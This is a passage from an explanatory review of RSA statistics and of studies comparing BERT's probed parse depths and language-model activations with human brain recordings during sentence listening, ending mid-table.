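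Each participant has one rho at each place and time, and the next step is to use a t-test to check whether the average across participants is above zero. With 8,196 points and 120 time steps, this requires almost a million tests, of which nearly 10,000 would pass a threshold of p < 0.01 by chance.

A cluster-based permutation test deals with this by judging groups of neighbouring results together:

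1. Keep only the places and times where the t-value passes a threshold.
2. Join those that are next to each other in space or time into clusters, and add up the t-values in each cluster.
3. Pick participants at random and reverse the sign of every rho in their maps. If the model RDM has no relation to brain activity, a participant's rho is as likely to be negative as positive, so the reversed maps are just as plausible as the real ones.
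4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on the altered maps and note the largest cluster sum.
5. Do this thousands of times, and count how often chance produces a cluster at least as large as the real one.

If a real cluster has a sum of 120, and 150 out of 5,000 random versions contain a cluster with a sum at least that large, the real cluster's p-value is 0.03. This p-value applies to the cluster as a whole, so it doesn't show that the match began at the cluster's first millisecond or that it reached every point inside the cluster's border, although a map of significant clusters is easy to misread that way.

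### Distances without directions

RSA is general because it discards information, some of which matters for whether a network uses a parse. An RDM contains distances but no directions. If two networks stored depth along different directions in their hidden states, and a probe recovered the same depths from both, their RDMs would be identical. A match with the brain therefore doesn't show which direction to change in an intervention, or whether the network's later layers depend on the direction the probe found.

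With one number per sentence, RSA also does not distinguish high values from low ones. Suppose the four sentences in the example had depths of 1.9, 1.5, 0.7 and 0.2, which reverses their order. The depth differences would then fall in the same order as the neural dissimilarities, and rho would rise from 0.886 to 1 even though the measure ranks the sentences backwards. Lyu and colleagues had to allow for this when separating a noun's tendency to perform actions from its tendency to undergo them. They expressed the two tendencies as ratios, each the inverse of the other, which would have produced the same RDM on a logarithmic scale.

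Geometry and function can also be weakly related. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows this mathematically for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by a matrix. Many different sets of weights make such a network compute the same function. Unless a further constraint ties the internal representation to the task, the weights can drift without changing what the network computes, while the RSA correlation between networks fluctuates unpredictably. The correlation reliably reflected functional similarity only where the constraints allowed a single similarity matrix. Language models are not linear, but the result shows that similar RDMs do not in general imply similar computations.

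### Unequal noise

Noise in the recordings makes any two patterns look further apart than they are. Noise that is the same for every sentence does little harm, because it raises all squared distances equally and doesn't change their ranks. The ranks can change if some sentences are noisier than others, or if two recordings share some of their noise. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found, mainly in fMRI, that the usual practice of first estimating activity patterns by regression adds spurious structure to the similarity matrix.

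Cross-validated distances remove the bias that noise causes. Researchers estimate the difference between two stimuli twice, from independent recordings, and multiply the two estimates. Because the noise in the two estimates is unrelated, it cancels on average. This method requires playing every sentence more than once, but Lyu and colleagues played each sentence only once. Repetition also makes a garden-path sentence much less surprising.

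Van den Bosch and colleagues write that when an experiment has unequal noise and no repetitions, even the ranks of the dissimilarities can't be estimated correctly, and a different design is the best option. Lyu and colleagues played the sentences in a different random order to each participant, which reduces the danger because slow drifts in the recording are then unlikely to line up with parse depth in everyone.

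### New listeners and new sentences

An RDM for 120 sentences has 7,140 entries, but they are far from independent. Each sentence appears in 119 pairs, so one unusual recording affects 119 entries. A significance test that treated the pairs as independent observations would greatly overstate the evidence.

The t-test across participants avoids this mistake because it uses one rho from each person. It supports a claim about new people who hear the same sentences. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, stress that the conclusion must stay restricted to the exact stimuli in the experiment. This restriction is serious for a claim about parse structure in general. If the sentences with deep verbs happen to contain rarer nouns, every listener hears the same rare nouns, and adding more listeners only makes the accidental effect more significant.

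One way to generalise to both new people and new sentences is a bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly draw random samples from their own data, with replacement, and see how much the result varies. Schütt and colleagues showed that the obvious version, which resamples participants and sentences together, counts measurement noise three times. Let P be the variance due to the choice of participants, S the variance due to the choice of sentences, and N the variance due to noise. Their correction combines three bootstraps:

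```
resampling participants only:   P + N
resampling sentences only:      S + N
resampling both:                P + S + 3N

corrected estimate:  2 × [(P + N) + (S + N)] − (P + S + 3N)  =  P + S + N
```

In tests on recordings from the visual cortex of mice, the corrected estimate was accurate with 40 or more stimuli. Van den Bosch and colleagues say that tests across participants alone are still by far the most common in RSA.

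### How large should rho be?

Rhos from real recordings can be very small even when a model is right, because the neural RDMs are noisy and differ from person to person. To judge a rho of 0.05, we need to know how high a rho the best possible model could reach. The noise ceiling estimates this with two bounds. For the upper bound, researchers find the single RDM with the highest average correlation with the participants' RDMs, which is a correlation no model can exceed. With Spearman's rho, they find this RDM by ranking each participant's dissimilarities and averaging the ranks. For the lower bound, they leave out one participant at a time, build the best RDM from the others and correlate it with the RDM of the person left out.

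A model with a rho of 0.05 fits about as well as the data allow if the ceiling lies between 0.04 and 0.08, but leaves most of what the listeners have in common unexplained if the ceiling lies between 0.30 and 0.40. Even a correct measure of parse depth could fall well short of the ceiling, because the ceiling also covers everything else that listeners share, including their responses to the sound of the sentences.

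A rho significantly above zero is weak evidence for a particular model. Schütt and colleagues explain that correlations between RDMs tend to be positive even for very different representations, because physically similar stimuli tend to be close together in all of them. They warn against treating significance alone as support for a model, and recommend comparing the model's fit with that of alternative models and with the noise ceiling. Testing whether parse depth fits better than other properties of the same sentences is therefore more informative than testing whether its rho is above zero.

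### Encoding models

The main alternative to RSA is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from features of the stimulus or from hidden states. Researchers fit a weight for each feature on some sentences, then use the weights to predict activity at each sensor or brain location for the remaining sentences. Toneva and Wehbe used this method to compare the layers of language models with the brain.

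RSA in its basic form fits no weights, so every dimension of a hidden state counts towards the distances without reweighting. An encoding model can give a large weight to a few useful dimensions and ignore the rest. It also makes explicit predictions for new sentences, which RSA doesn't. But van den Bosch and colleagues note that when the features number in the thousands, even the largest datasets are insufficient to determine the weights, and seemingly minor choices about how to constrain them can change the results substantially.

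These objections are much weaker for parse depth than for whole hidden states. Each sentence has one depth, so the regression fits a single weight at each place and time. The sign of that weight shows whether activity rises or falls with depth, which RSA can't show, and the held-out sentences directly test the fit on new material. RSA is better suited to questions about the overall arrangement of many sentences, or to measures with several dimensions when the researcher has a reason to fix their relative weights in advance. The methods can also be combined. *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* describes a procedure, originally from Konkle and Alvarez, that adds an encoding model to RSA to relate a network's representations to those in the brain.

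## Does brain activity during listening follow the parse depths read from BERT?

Lyu and colleagues played garden-path sentences to 16 people and found that the differences in brain activity between sentences partly matched the differences in BERT's parse depths. The match was statistically significant at all three words they examined. They also concluded that listeners begin with one reading of these sentences and later switch to another, but the evidence for the switch is weaker.

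### Two readings of the same words

The experiment centred on 60 pairs of spoken sentences. The two sentences in each pair differed only in their first verb. For example, "The dog found in the park was covered in mud" was paired with "The dog walked in the park was covered in mud".

Until "was" appears, the first verb could have depth 0 on the active reading (the dog finds something or goes for a walk) or depth 2 on the passive reading (somebody finds the dog or takes it for a walk). "Was" rules out the active reading in both sentences.

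"Find" usually takes an object, so when a listener hears "in the park" instead of the thing found, the active reading becomes less plausible. "Walk" needs no object, so "in the park" fits the active reading, and "was" comes as more of a surprise. The other sentence pairs use the same contrast. In VALEX, a database of English verb usage, the average probability of a direct object is 0.71 for the verbs used like "found" and 0.44 for those used like "walked".

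The noun also affects which reading is more likely. "The king found" favours the active reading more strongly than "The dog found", because people rarely find kings. Lyu and colleagues think that listeners weigh such knowledge together with grammar from the start, a view known as the constraint-based account. On an older, two-stage account, listeners first parse by grammar alone and then check whether the result is plausible. Because Lyu and colleagues favour the constraint-based account, they took depths from BERT instead of from a linguist's tree. In the tree for the passive reading, the first verb has depth 2 whether the noun is "king" or "dog", but BERT's estimate can differ between the two nouns.

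Seventeen native speakers of British English took part, and the researchers excluded one who became sleepy. Each person heard 360 sentences, but the analysis used only the 120 garden-path sentences. The other 240 had different structures so that listeners would not get used to a single pattern. Occasional yes-or-no questions kept people attentive.

The researchers cut three 600-millisecond stretches, called epochs, from each recording. These start at the onset of the first verb, the preposition ("in") and the main verb. In 15 of the 60 sets, the main verb follows an auxiliary, as in "was covered", and the third epoch starts at the auxiliary, which is enough to settle the reading. The researchers also marked each word's uniqueness point, the earliest moment when the sounds heard so far fit only that word. A match that begins before this point cannot depend on the listener having recognised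 the word.

The researchers analyzed all 120 sentences together so that the parse depths would vary as widely as possible. For each epoch, they compared a 120 by 120 representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) of brain activity at each location and time with RDMs from several measures.

Two of these measures were the whole parse depth vector and the depth of the first verb alone. The third was the *interpretative mismatch*, the cosine distance between BERT's depth vector and the depth vector of the tree for one of the readings. For "The dog found", the tree depths are (2, 1, 0) on the active reading and (2, 1, 2) on the passive one. If BERT's depths for "The" and "dog" were exactly 2 and 1, the two mismatches would depend on the depth of "found" as follows:

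| Estimated depth of "found" | Mismatch with active reading | Mismatch with passive reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.255 |
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| 1.5 | 0.170 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.000 |

A small mismatch means that BERT's depths are close to that reading. The sentence has a new pair of mismatches after every word.

### How people completed the sentences

Before turning to the brain, the researchers checked how people interpret these sentences. In two pre-tests, people who took no part in the main experiment heard the beginning of a sentence and completed it. Thirty people heard fragments that stopped after the first verb, and 18 heard fragments that stopped after the prepositional phrase ("in the park"). Lyu and colleagues give the average probability of each kind of completion, of which these are the most informative:

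| Fragment | Completion begins with | "Found" sentences | "Walked" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog found/walked" | a direct object | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| | a prepositional phrase | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| "The dog found/walked in the park" | a main verb | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| | nothing (a full stop) | 0.05 | 0.26 |

In the second pre-test, people's completions showed which reading they had adopted. Those who continued "The dog found in the park" with a main verb must have taken "found" as passive, while those who ended the sentence there must have taken it as the main verb. People adopted the passive reading in about two-thirds of completions for the "found" sentences and one-eighth for the "walked" sentences. The probability of a passive reading varied a good deal within each type, and the two distributions overlapped, so the verb's type alone does not determine the reading.

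The first pre-test is less informative. "The dog found a ball" and "The dog walked in the garden" both have an active reading, so we can learn about the verb's grammar from the choice between an object and a prepositional phrase, but very little about whether people had considered the passive reading.

Lyu and colleagues also measured the nouns and verbs in 3.4 billion words of text from the British National Corpus, Wikipedia and the web. For each noun, they counted how often it names the one who acts (the agent) and how often the one acted upon (the patient). For each verb, they counted uses with and without a direct object. They then combined the counts:

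```
agenthood      = agent count / patient count          patienthood     = 1 / agenthood
transitivity   = uses with object / other uses        intransitivity  = 1 / transitivity

passive index  = patienthood × transitivity
active index   = agenthood × intransitivity
```

If a noun appears 300 times as an agent and 100 times as a patient, and the verb has an object in 800 of its 1,000 uses, the passive index is 100/300 × 800/200, or 1.33. The active index is the reciprocal, 0.75. A high passive index means that the noun and verb together favour the passive reading when "in the park" follows the verb with no object in between. People's completions correlated significantly with these indices.

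### How BERT's depths moved between the readings

In the "found" sentences, BERT's median depth for the first verb rose steadily towards 2 as more words arrived. In the "walked" sentences, it first tended to fall towards 0 and rose only when the main verb appeared. This resembles how people read the sentences. By the end of "in the park", most people have adopted the passive reading of the "found" sentences, but few have for the "walked" sentences.

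These are medians, and the paths of individual sentences were scattered and crossed one another. Lyu and colleagues took the scatter as a sign that BERT's depths respond to the particular words of each sentence. One of the three reviewers pointed out, in comments *eLife* published with the study, that the paths might be noisy. The researchers agreed that some noise was likely, but replied that the depths correlate with the properties of the words, which pure noise would not do.

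From the preposition to the main verb, sentences whose BERT parse depths were closer to the passive reading tended to have verbs that were more transitive, a higher passive index and a lower active index. BERT's depths also correlated with the probability that people would supply a main verb.

A reviewer asked how well the word statistics alone would explain people's completions. In response, the researchers fitted two regressions to each kind of completion, one with four corpus measures as predictors and one with BERT's depths for the words so far. The table gives the adjusted r², the share of the variation explained after a penalty for the number of predictors:

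| Completion | Corpus measures | BERT's depths |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object after the first verb | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Prepositional phrase after the first verb | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Main verb after "in the park" | 0.12 | 0.44 |

BERT's depths did far better on the last row, the only one that shows which reading people took. This is the study's best evidence that the depths capture something about how people understand the sentences, and it doesn't depend on brain recordings. After the first verb, the depths explained almost nothing, and the verb's depth did not correlate with its transitivity. Lyu and colleagues explain that the probe estimates the structure of the words so far and does not predict the next one, and that both kinds of completion fit the active reading. This defence is reasonable, but BERT's depths at the first verb still lack the behavioural support they have later in the sentence.

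### The word "The" had the wrong depth

A reviewer noticed that BERT's depth estimate for "The" at the start of the sentence seemed to change with the verb. It should not, because the word has depth 2 on both readings. Lyu and colleagues confirmed that the estimate differed significantly between the "found" and "walked" sentences and was correlated with the estimate for the first verb. They suggest that contextual information "leaked" into the estimate while they trained the probe.

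They argue that this probably had little effect on the brain results. To measure how much each position contributes to the depth vectors, they shuffled the depths at that position across sentences, kept the others fixed, and measured how much the vectors changed. The vectors changed least when the shuffled position held "The" or "the", and most when it held a noun or verb.

The test makes "The" an unlikely source of the match with brain activity, but a larger worry remains. "The" has a fixed place in the tree, so something other than its place must have changed its estimated depth. The same influence could also affect the estimates for the noun and the verb, where it would be much harder to notice because those estimates are expected to vary.

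### At the first verb

BERT's depth vector for "The dog found" matched brain activity in frontal and temporal regions of both hemispheres. The match started when the verb began and ended around the verb's uniqueness point. The depth of the verb alone matched activity in similar regions for longer, and this match peaked exactly at the uniqueness point.

A match at the verb's onset is too early to reflect the verb, because the listener has not yet heard any of "found", while BERT receives the whole written word. One reviewer asked how a match could occur this early when both sentences in a pair start with the same noun phrase. Lyu and colleagues replied that the nouns differ between pairs. The RDM compares all 120 sentences, so it compares "dog" with "king" as well as "found" with "walked", and differences between nouns could appear in both BERT's depths and the brain. They added this explanation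 to the paper.

The reply is plausible, but if different nouns produce the early match, then brain activity and BERT's parse depths both differ between "dog" and "king", possibly for reasons unrelated to sentence structure. The reviewer had also observed that the noun's tendency to be an agent or a patient did not match brain activity in this epoch, so that tendency is not the obvious explanation. The match with the verb's own depth peaks at the uniqueness point, which is better evidence of a response to the verb, though that depth also depends on the noun before it.

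### At the preposition and the main verb

In the two later epochs, the depth vector matched activity mainly in left frontal and temporal regions. These matches started only after listeners could have recognised the word, so the objection about timing does not apply to them. At the main verb, the match extended to left prefrontal and inferior parietal regions of the multiple-demand network, which is active in many kinds of difficult task. Across all three epochs, the longest-lasting effects were in the left inferior frontal gyrus and the front of the left temporal lobe.

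Lyu and colleagues interpret the shift from both hemispheres to the left as a change in the kind of structure listeners have to build. In "The dog found", the words linked in the tree are adjacent, whereas the later words require links across a distance. But the researchers inferred the shift by comparing maps of where the match reached significance, and did not test the difference between the hemispheres directly. A match that is significant on the left and falls just short on the right looks one-sided on such a map, even if the two sides hardly differ. The depth vector also grows from three numbers at the first verb to four at the preposition and seven at the main verb, so brain activity is not compared with quite the same measure in each epoch.

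Working memory might account for part of the match. On the passive reading of "The dog found", the listener has to keep the unfinished part of the sentence in mind while waiting for the main verb, which has already arrived on the active reading. A reviewer noted that earlier studies had attributed similar differences in brain activity to memory load. Lyu and colleagues accepted the point and mentioned memory demands in the revised paper as a possible reason for the prefrontal effects. They said their experiment could not separate memory load from a representation of the structure, because nobody can say exactly how many unfinished parts a listener is holding in mind while the sentence is ambiguous.

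### Did listeners switch from the active to the passive reading?

At the first verb, brain activity followed the mismatch with the active reading but not the mismatch with the passive reading. At the preposition, it followed the passive mismatch but not the active one. At the main verb, the passive mismatch again fit brain activity better, but only marginally (cluster p = 0.06). Lyu and colleagues conclude that listeners generally preferred the active reading at first, consistent with a well-known tendency to take the first noun of a sentence as the agent, and might start to favour the passive reading once the prepositional phrase began.

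The account is believable, and the completions people gave after "in the park" support it for the "found" sentences. The completions for the "walked" sentences count against it, since people supplied a main verb in only 12% of them. The brain analysis pools both types of sentence.

The statistics also don't fully support the conclusion. Lyu and colleagues expect brain activity to match only the distance from the reading that listeners are considering. But RSA on a single number per sentence gives the same result if high and low values are reversed. A brain region whose activity varied with the distance from the active reading would therefore produce a match whether listeners were adopting that reading or rejecting it.

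The table of mismatches above shows a further difficulty. If only the depth of "found" varies, both mismatches depend on that depth alone, and one falls whenever the other rises. But the active mismatch barely changes between depths 0 and 0.5 and changes most between 1.5 and 2, so it mainly separates sentences that are already close to the passive reading, while the passive mismatch mainly separates those close to the active reading. If brain activity matches one mismatch and not the other, this may therefore reflect which sentences are easiest to tell apart in the recordings, and it is not obvious how to infer from that which reading listeners prefer. In the real data the depths of "The" and "dog" vary too, which makes the relationship between the mismatches more complicated but does not remove the problem.

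The researchers tested the active and passive mismatches separately against zero, but did not test whether either fitted significantly better than the other. Because of this, and because the result at the main verb was marginal, the switch is best regarded as a hypothesis consistent with the data.

Another reviewer asked whether listeners might hold both readings in mind at once. Lyu and colleagues answered that their method does not test this directly. They found only one preferred reading in each epoch, but not detecting a second is weak evidence that listeners did not hold one. They suggest that language models with a recurrent memory, which carry a state forward from word to word, might suit the question better than BERT.

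### Revising the first verb

When "was" arrives, a listener who took "found" or "walked" as the main verb has to revise that reading. To look for this revision, Lyu and colleagues calculated the change in the first verb's BERT parse depth from when that verb first appeared to when the main verb arrived. This change matched brain activity in left posterior temporal and inferior parietal regions at the main verb's uniqueness point, and the match then spread forward through the temporal lobe.

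After the main verb ended, the match between brain activity and the *change* in depth faded, and a match with the *new* depth appeared. The two matches overlapped in the front of the left temporal lobe. The match with the new depth later reached temporal and parietal regions on the right. According to the researchers, listeners revise their reading of the first verb as soon as they recognise the main verb, and brain activity reflects the change in depth before it reflects the new depth.

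This analysis relies on the fact that BERT's state for "found" can change when "was" arrives. The same probe on a left-to-right model's state for "found" would give a difference of zero in every sentence. Counts of how nouns and verbs behave in general also stay the same when "was" arrives. The two effects occur in the order expected of a real revision. However, "was" is likely to be least expected in the sentences that need the most revision, so the match between brain activity and the change in depth could partly reflect surprise.

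Both measures also matched activity attributed to the left hippocampus, which the researchers connect with memory for events. This location is less certain than the timing, because minimum-norm estimates spread activity widely. A reviewer raised the same concern about the study's emphasis on regions outside the classical language areas. The researchers agreed that MEG locates activity imprecisely, but thought the peaks in some distant regions, such as the precuneus, were unlikely to be artefacts.

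### From word knowledge to structure

The corpus measures also matched brain activity in some epochs. The noun's agenthood matched it at the preposition and its patienthood at the main verb, both earlier than the depth vector did. Lyu and colleagues suggest that listeners consider who is likely to do what before they settle on the structure of the whole fragment.

They also built a *non-directional index* by multiplying the logarithms of the two ratios. It is high when the noun and the verb favour the same reading, whichever reading that is. In the example above, the index is low, at log 3 × log 1/4 or about −1.5, because the noun makes a good agent but the verb needs an object, which counts against the active reading once listeners hear "in the park". Inverting both ratios flips both signs and leaves the product unchanged. The non-directional index matched activity in both hemispheres from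 soon after the main verb began until the verb ended. The passive index matched activity later, in the right frontal and temporal regions, once listeners could recognise the main verb. This happened at almost the same time as the depth vector matched activity on the left.

Because of this timing, the researchers tested whether one measure influences the other. They took the maps of how well each measure fitted the brain over time and reduced each set to a few components, each a group of places where the fit rises and falls together. They then ran a Granger analysis, which tests whether the past of one time series improves predictions of another beyond what that series' own past allows. Between the two measures, the significant links ran only from the passive index to the depth vector, including links from the right hemisphere to the left. They conclude that a rough estimate of the event's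 plausibility in the right hemisphere might influence the structure in the left.

This interpretation is tentative because a Granger link shows only that one series helps predict another. A third process that reached the right hemisphere slightly before the left would create such a link without any influence between them. The series in this analysis are also correlations between RDMs, so they track how well a measure fits at each moment rather than how active a region is. The result is that a good fit for the passive index tends to precede a good fit for the depth vector, which does not show that one part of the brain sends information to another.

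### What does BERT add?

The most persistent criticism in the reviews was that the study might not need a language model. BERT's depths correlate with people's completions and with word statistics, so one reviewer asked whether BERT provides something those data lack or only saves the work of collecting them. Lyu and colleagues responded by running the simpler measures through the same RSA and, in two epochs, recalculating the match with BERT's depth vector after controlling for a simpler measure. Another reviewer found the analysis overcomplicated when the sentences differ only in how transitive the first verb is. The researchers replied that the reading also depends on the noun and the prepositional phrase.

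| Simpler measure | Epoch | Significant match by itself? | Controlled for when testing the depth vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity of the first verb, from the corpus or from completions | First verb | No | No |
| Probability of a prepositional phrase in completions | Preposition | No | Yes |
| Probability of a main verb in completions | Main verb | No | Yes |
| Agenthood of the noun | Preposition | Yes | No |
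| Patienthood of the noun | Main verb | Yes | No |
| Non-directional index | Main verb | Yes | No |
| Passive index | Main verb | Yes | No |

The match with the depth vector changed little in both epochs where the researchers applied a control. At the main verb, the main change was the loss of an effect in the left dorsal frontal regions about 380 milliseconds after the word began.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rival measure that doesn't correlate with the neural RDM cannot reduce the correlation for depth in a partial correlation. It can even raise it slightly. If depth had a rho of 0.050 with the brain, and the rival had a rho of 0.4 with depth and 0 with the brain, the partial rho would be 0.055. The two completion probabilities had no significant match with the brain, so controlling for them could do little to reduce the correlation for depth. The last four measures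 in the table might have reduced it, but the researchers did not control for them. They explain that they left out the passive index because it matched activity in the right hemisphere, while the depth vector matched activity in the left. That is a fair reason for leaving out the passive index, but it doesn't apply to the noun's agenthood and patienthood or the non-directional index, whose effects included the left hemisphere.

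Lyu and colleagues claim more broadly that BERT's depths fit brain activity better than the behavioural and corpus measures do. This claim depends mostly on one kind of measure reaching significance where another did not, without a direct test of the difference. The comparison is also uneven, because a depth vector holds several continuous numbers for each sentence, while a completion probability is a single number from at most 18 or 30 people.

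When the depth of the first verb was calculated from people's completions, without BERT, it did not significantly match brain activity. This null result deserves more attention than it received, because the measure is the closest human counterpart to BERT's depth for the verb. A reviewer suggested the measure, and the researchers calculated it as a weighted average, 0 × the probability of the active reading + 2 × the probability of the passive reading. With the average completions after "in the park", for example, it would come to 1.32 for the "found" sentences and 0.24 for the "walked" ones.

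If the brain activity reflects how listeners read the verb, a measure taken directly from people's readings should match it, but the completion probabilities do not. This may be because the completions are coarse and came from people other than the listeners. It could also be because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, completions reflect what people expect before the next word, whereas BERT's depths at the preposition and the main verb already include that word. But BERT's depths may also match the brain activity because of something other than the reading, such as information about the individual words. The study's data are not enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

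In their first assessment of the study by Lyu and colleagues, the editors called the evidence "solid" and asked for a clearer account of what the language model contributes. In their final assessment, they called the study "valuable" and its evidence "convincing". One reviewer wrote after the revision that it was still unclear whether the model added much to the findings.

### How many layers, and how strong a match?

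The researchers had depths from five layers of BERT (12 to 16), and testing five versions of a measure makes a false positive more likely than testing one. They corrected for this across all of BERT's layers when they correlated its depths with completions and word statistics. For the brain analysis, they describe a cluster-based permutation test, which corrects across places and times, but no correction across layers or across the 12 model RDMs that they tested.

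If the five layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The true chance must be lower, because neighbouring layers produce similar depths, but it is still above 5%. Correcting for multiple comparisons would raise the already marginal p-value of 0.06 for the passive mismatch at the main verb.

The paper also uses different layers for its main results and gives no rule for choosing them. The depth vector at the main verb comes from layer 14, which had the best root accuracy, but the results at the first verb come from layer 13. Some findings clearly do not depend on this choice, because Lyu and colleagues also show significant matches for the depth vector at the main verb in layers 13 and 15, and for the first verb's own depth in both layers 13 and 14. They show the mismatches in only one layer, which is another reason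 to trust the depth results more than the switch between readings.

The size of the match is hard to judge. The original figures showed only t-values for significant clusters, and a reviewer objected that this was a long way from the data. In the revision, the researchers added plots of each participant's rho over time in every region with a significant effect, which show how consistent the effect is across people. But these regions were selected for having a significant match, so the average rho in them will tend to be too high. The analysis also lacks a noise ceiling, so we don't know what fraction of listeners' shared activity BERT's depths could account for.

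The reviewers also asked about intonation, which listeners can use to identify the intended reading but BERT never receives. The researchers replied that one speaker had recorded all the sentences with neutral intonation, so intonation should not differ systematically between the two types.

### What the study says about BERT itself

Lyu and colleagues say that the parse depths read from BERT incorporate the constraints that nouns and verbs place on a sentence, and that they align with listeners' behaviour and brain activity. They present this as support for using neural networks as computational models in brain research. They note that BERT can learn properties related to sentence structure from its training text, although nobody designed it to parse sentences. They do not claim that BERT relies on the depths to predict words.

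The experiment could not have supported a claim that BERT uses the parse depths. The researchers read the hidden states of a pretrained BERT without changing them, and they did not train the model further or use it to predict words. People in the pre-tests completed "The dog found in the park", but BERT did not, so the study doesn't establish whether BERT assigns "was" a higher probability in the sentences where its depth for the first verb is closer to 2. That comparison would need no brain recordings, but it would still show only a correlation, since it would not intervene on the hidden states.

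## Do other recordings show tree structure shared by language models and brains?

Several other groups have looked for syntax shared by networks and brains, often using electrodes inside the skull, and some report finding it. Their evidence bears less directly on probes than the study by Lyu and colleagues, who compared brain activity with depths that a structural probe had recovered from BERT. The other groups measure syntax using an annotated tree or a network's whole hidden states. A match with an annotated tree is evidence only about the brain, because the tree doesn't come from the language model. If the match is with whole hidden states, it could come from anything those states contain. None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 described here clearly tests a parse recovered by a probe.

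Most of the recordings come from patients whose doctors implanted electrodes for clinical reasons, usually epilepsy. These electrodes pick up activity from the tissue around them, so researchers can locate a signal's source much more precisely than with EMEG. But researchers can record only where doctors placed the electrodes.

### Small vector spaces that code trees

Diego-Simón and colleagues offered the polar probe as a testable hypothesis about how the brain might represent trees. Orhan, Dehaene and Cohen (2026) tested a related idea in *Tree-like neural codes for syntax in the human brain*, using intracranial recordings of people listening to sentences. They described each word by its position in a small vector space that codes a tree, and measured how much of the variation in the recordings these positions explained. One such space is the ideal arrangement behind the structural probe,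 which has a separate direction for each link.

Orhan and colleagues tried both dependency trees, which link words in pairs, and constituent trees, which group words into nested phrases. Nelson, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Neurophysiological dynamics of phrase-structure building during sentence processing*, give the example "[happy linguists] [draw [a diagram]]", where "a diagram" is a phrase inside the larger phrase "draw a diagram".

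Orhan and colleagues have described this work in two conference abstracts, both titled *Tree-like neural codes for syntax in the human brain*, but do not seem to have published a full paper yet. They presented one at the October 2026 meeting of the Society for the Neurobiology of Language (SNL). The other is for the 2026 forum of the Federation of European Neuroscience Societies (FENS). Times in the table are relative to the end of each word.

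| What explains the recordings | SNL abstract | FENS abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent trees | −1.0 to 0 s | No effect |
| Features with one number per word | 0 to 0.5 s | 0 to 0.5 s |
| Dependency trees | 0.7 to 1.5 s | 0.8 to 1.2 s |

The SNL and FENS abstracts both report an effect of dependency trees, but they differ on constituent trees. In the SNL abstract, both kinds of tree explain variation that other features do not, and the researchers interpret the early effect of constituent trees as anticipation. The FENS abstract reports an effect for a dependency-tree model "but not for a constituent-tree model". The results may be compatible, because the constituent effect comes before the end of the word and the FENS abstract mentions only time windows after it. Neither abstract explains the difference, so the evidence is currently firmer for dependency trees.

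The timing is ambiguous for both trees. People usually say two or three words a second, so a window from 0.7 to 1.5 seconds after a word ends contains later words, and the second before the word ends contains earlier ones. Neighbouring words often have related positions in the tree. If "a" and "diagram" have similar vectors, the vector for "diagram" can predict activity that "a" produced, which would look like anticipation of "diagram".

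Because the response lasts this long, the brain must also hold vectors for several words at once. Suppose one word has the vector (1, 0) and the next has (0, 1). If the brain added them in a single space, the result would be (1, 1) whichever came first. With two copies of the space, one for each position, the two orders would give different results, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Orhan and colleagues compared two mechanisms, a "tape" and a "buffer", and found that the spaces predicted the recordings best when duplicated as a buffer would require. They liken this to the brain activity of monkeys performing a working memory task, in which items at different positions in a sequence have separate subspaces. The abstract does not define the tape or explain how it differs from the buffer.

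They also conclude that brains and networks share the tree-coding subspaces but buffer them differently. Some difference is unsurprising, because a transformer keeps a separate hidden state for every word and so has less need to fit several words into one pattern of activity.

A network's hidden states predict intracranial recordings well, but they contain thousands of numbers that are hard to interpret. Orhan and colleagues report that their tree vectors and single-number features together account for most of the network's success. They infer that the network predicts the brain well because part of its activation space also codes trees. This is their most important claim for probing and, if right, it is much more specific than the usual finding that hidden states as a whole predict the brain.

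But the claim covers both sets of features together. Suppose the network explained 10% of the variation in a recording, the single-number features explained 7 of those 10 points, and the trees added 1. Together, the two sets would account for most of the network's success, but the trees would contribute only a tenth of it. The abstracts don't give this breakdown, name the network, or report the number of patients or the size of the effects.

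The abstracts also leave unclear where the tree vectors came from. If the researchers trained a probe to find them in the network's hidden states, the results bear directly on what probes recover. If they built the vectors from annotated trees, the results show that the brain and the network both carry information about those trees, perhaps in quite different forms.

### Units that follow the rhythm of phrases and sentences

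An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, used rhythm to look for syntax. Their method comes from an MEG experiment that Nai Ding and colleagues published in 2016. As *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension* describes it, listeners heard a steady stream of syllables, each lasting 250 milliseconds. Every two syllables formed a phrase, and every two phrases formed a sentence. Syllables therefore arrived four times a second (4 Hz), phrases twice (2 Hz) and sentences once (1 Hz). Brain activity had peaks at all three rates, although the even timing of the syllables did not mark phrases or sentences.

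An and colleagues joined four-word English sentences, such as "fat rat sensed fear", or four-syllable Chinese ones into a continuous text. A language model's input has no timing, so they treated a unit's activations at successive words or syllables as readings taken a quarter of a second apart. A unit here is a single number inside the feed-forward part of a layer. They then measured how strongly each unit's activation repeated at 1 Hz and at 2 Hz.

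To select units, they shuffled the activations 1,000 times and kept units whose peak fell outside the range seen in 95% of shuffles. The selected units were spread almost evenly over all layers, so they also compared each unit's peak for the original text with its peak for the same text in scrambled word order. A unit counted as a sentence or phrase unit if the difference between the two peaks was at least two standard deviations above the average.

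The method gets its structure from the design of the sentences and its measure from the network's activations. Despite its name, it doesn't involve training a probe to predict a parse.

### Does following a rhythm amount to representing a tree?

A unit can follow the rhythm of phrases without representing a tree. If a unit responds in the same way to every four-word sentence, with activations x1 to x4, the strength of its two rhythms is:

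```
strength at 1 Hz = √((x1 − x3)² + (x2 − x4)²)
strength at 2 Hz = |x1 − x2 + x3 − x4|
```

Most of the English sentences have the same pattern as "fat rat sensed fear": a modifier, a noun, a verb and another noun. Here are four imaginary units:

| What the unit's activation tracks | fat | rat | sensed | fear | 1 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
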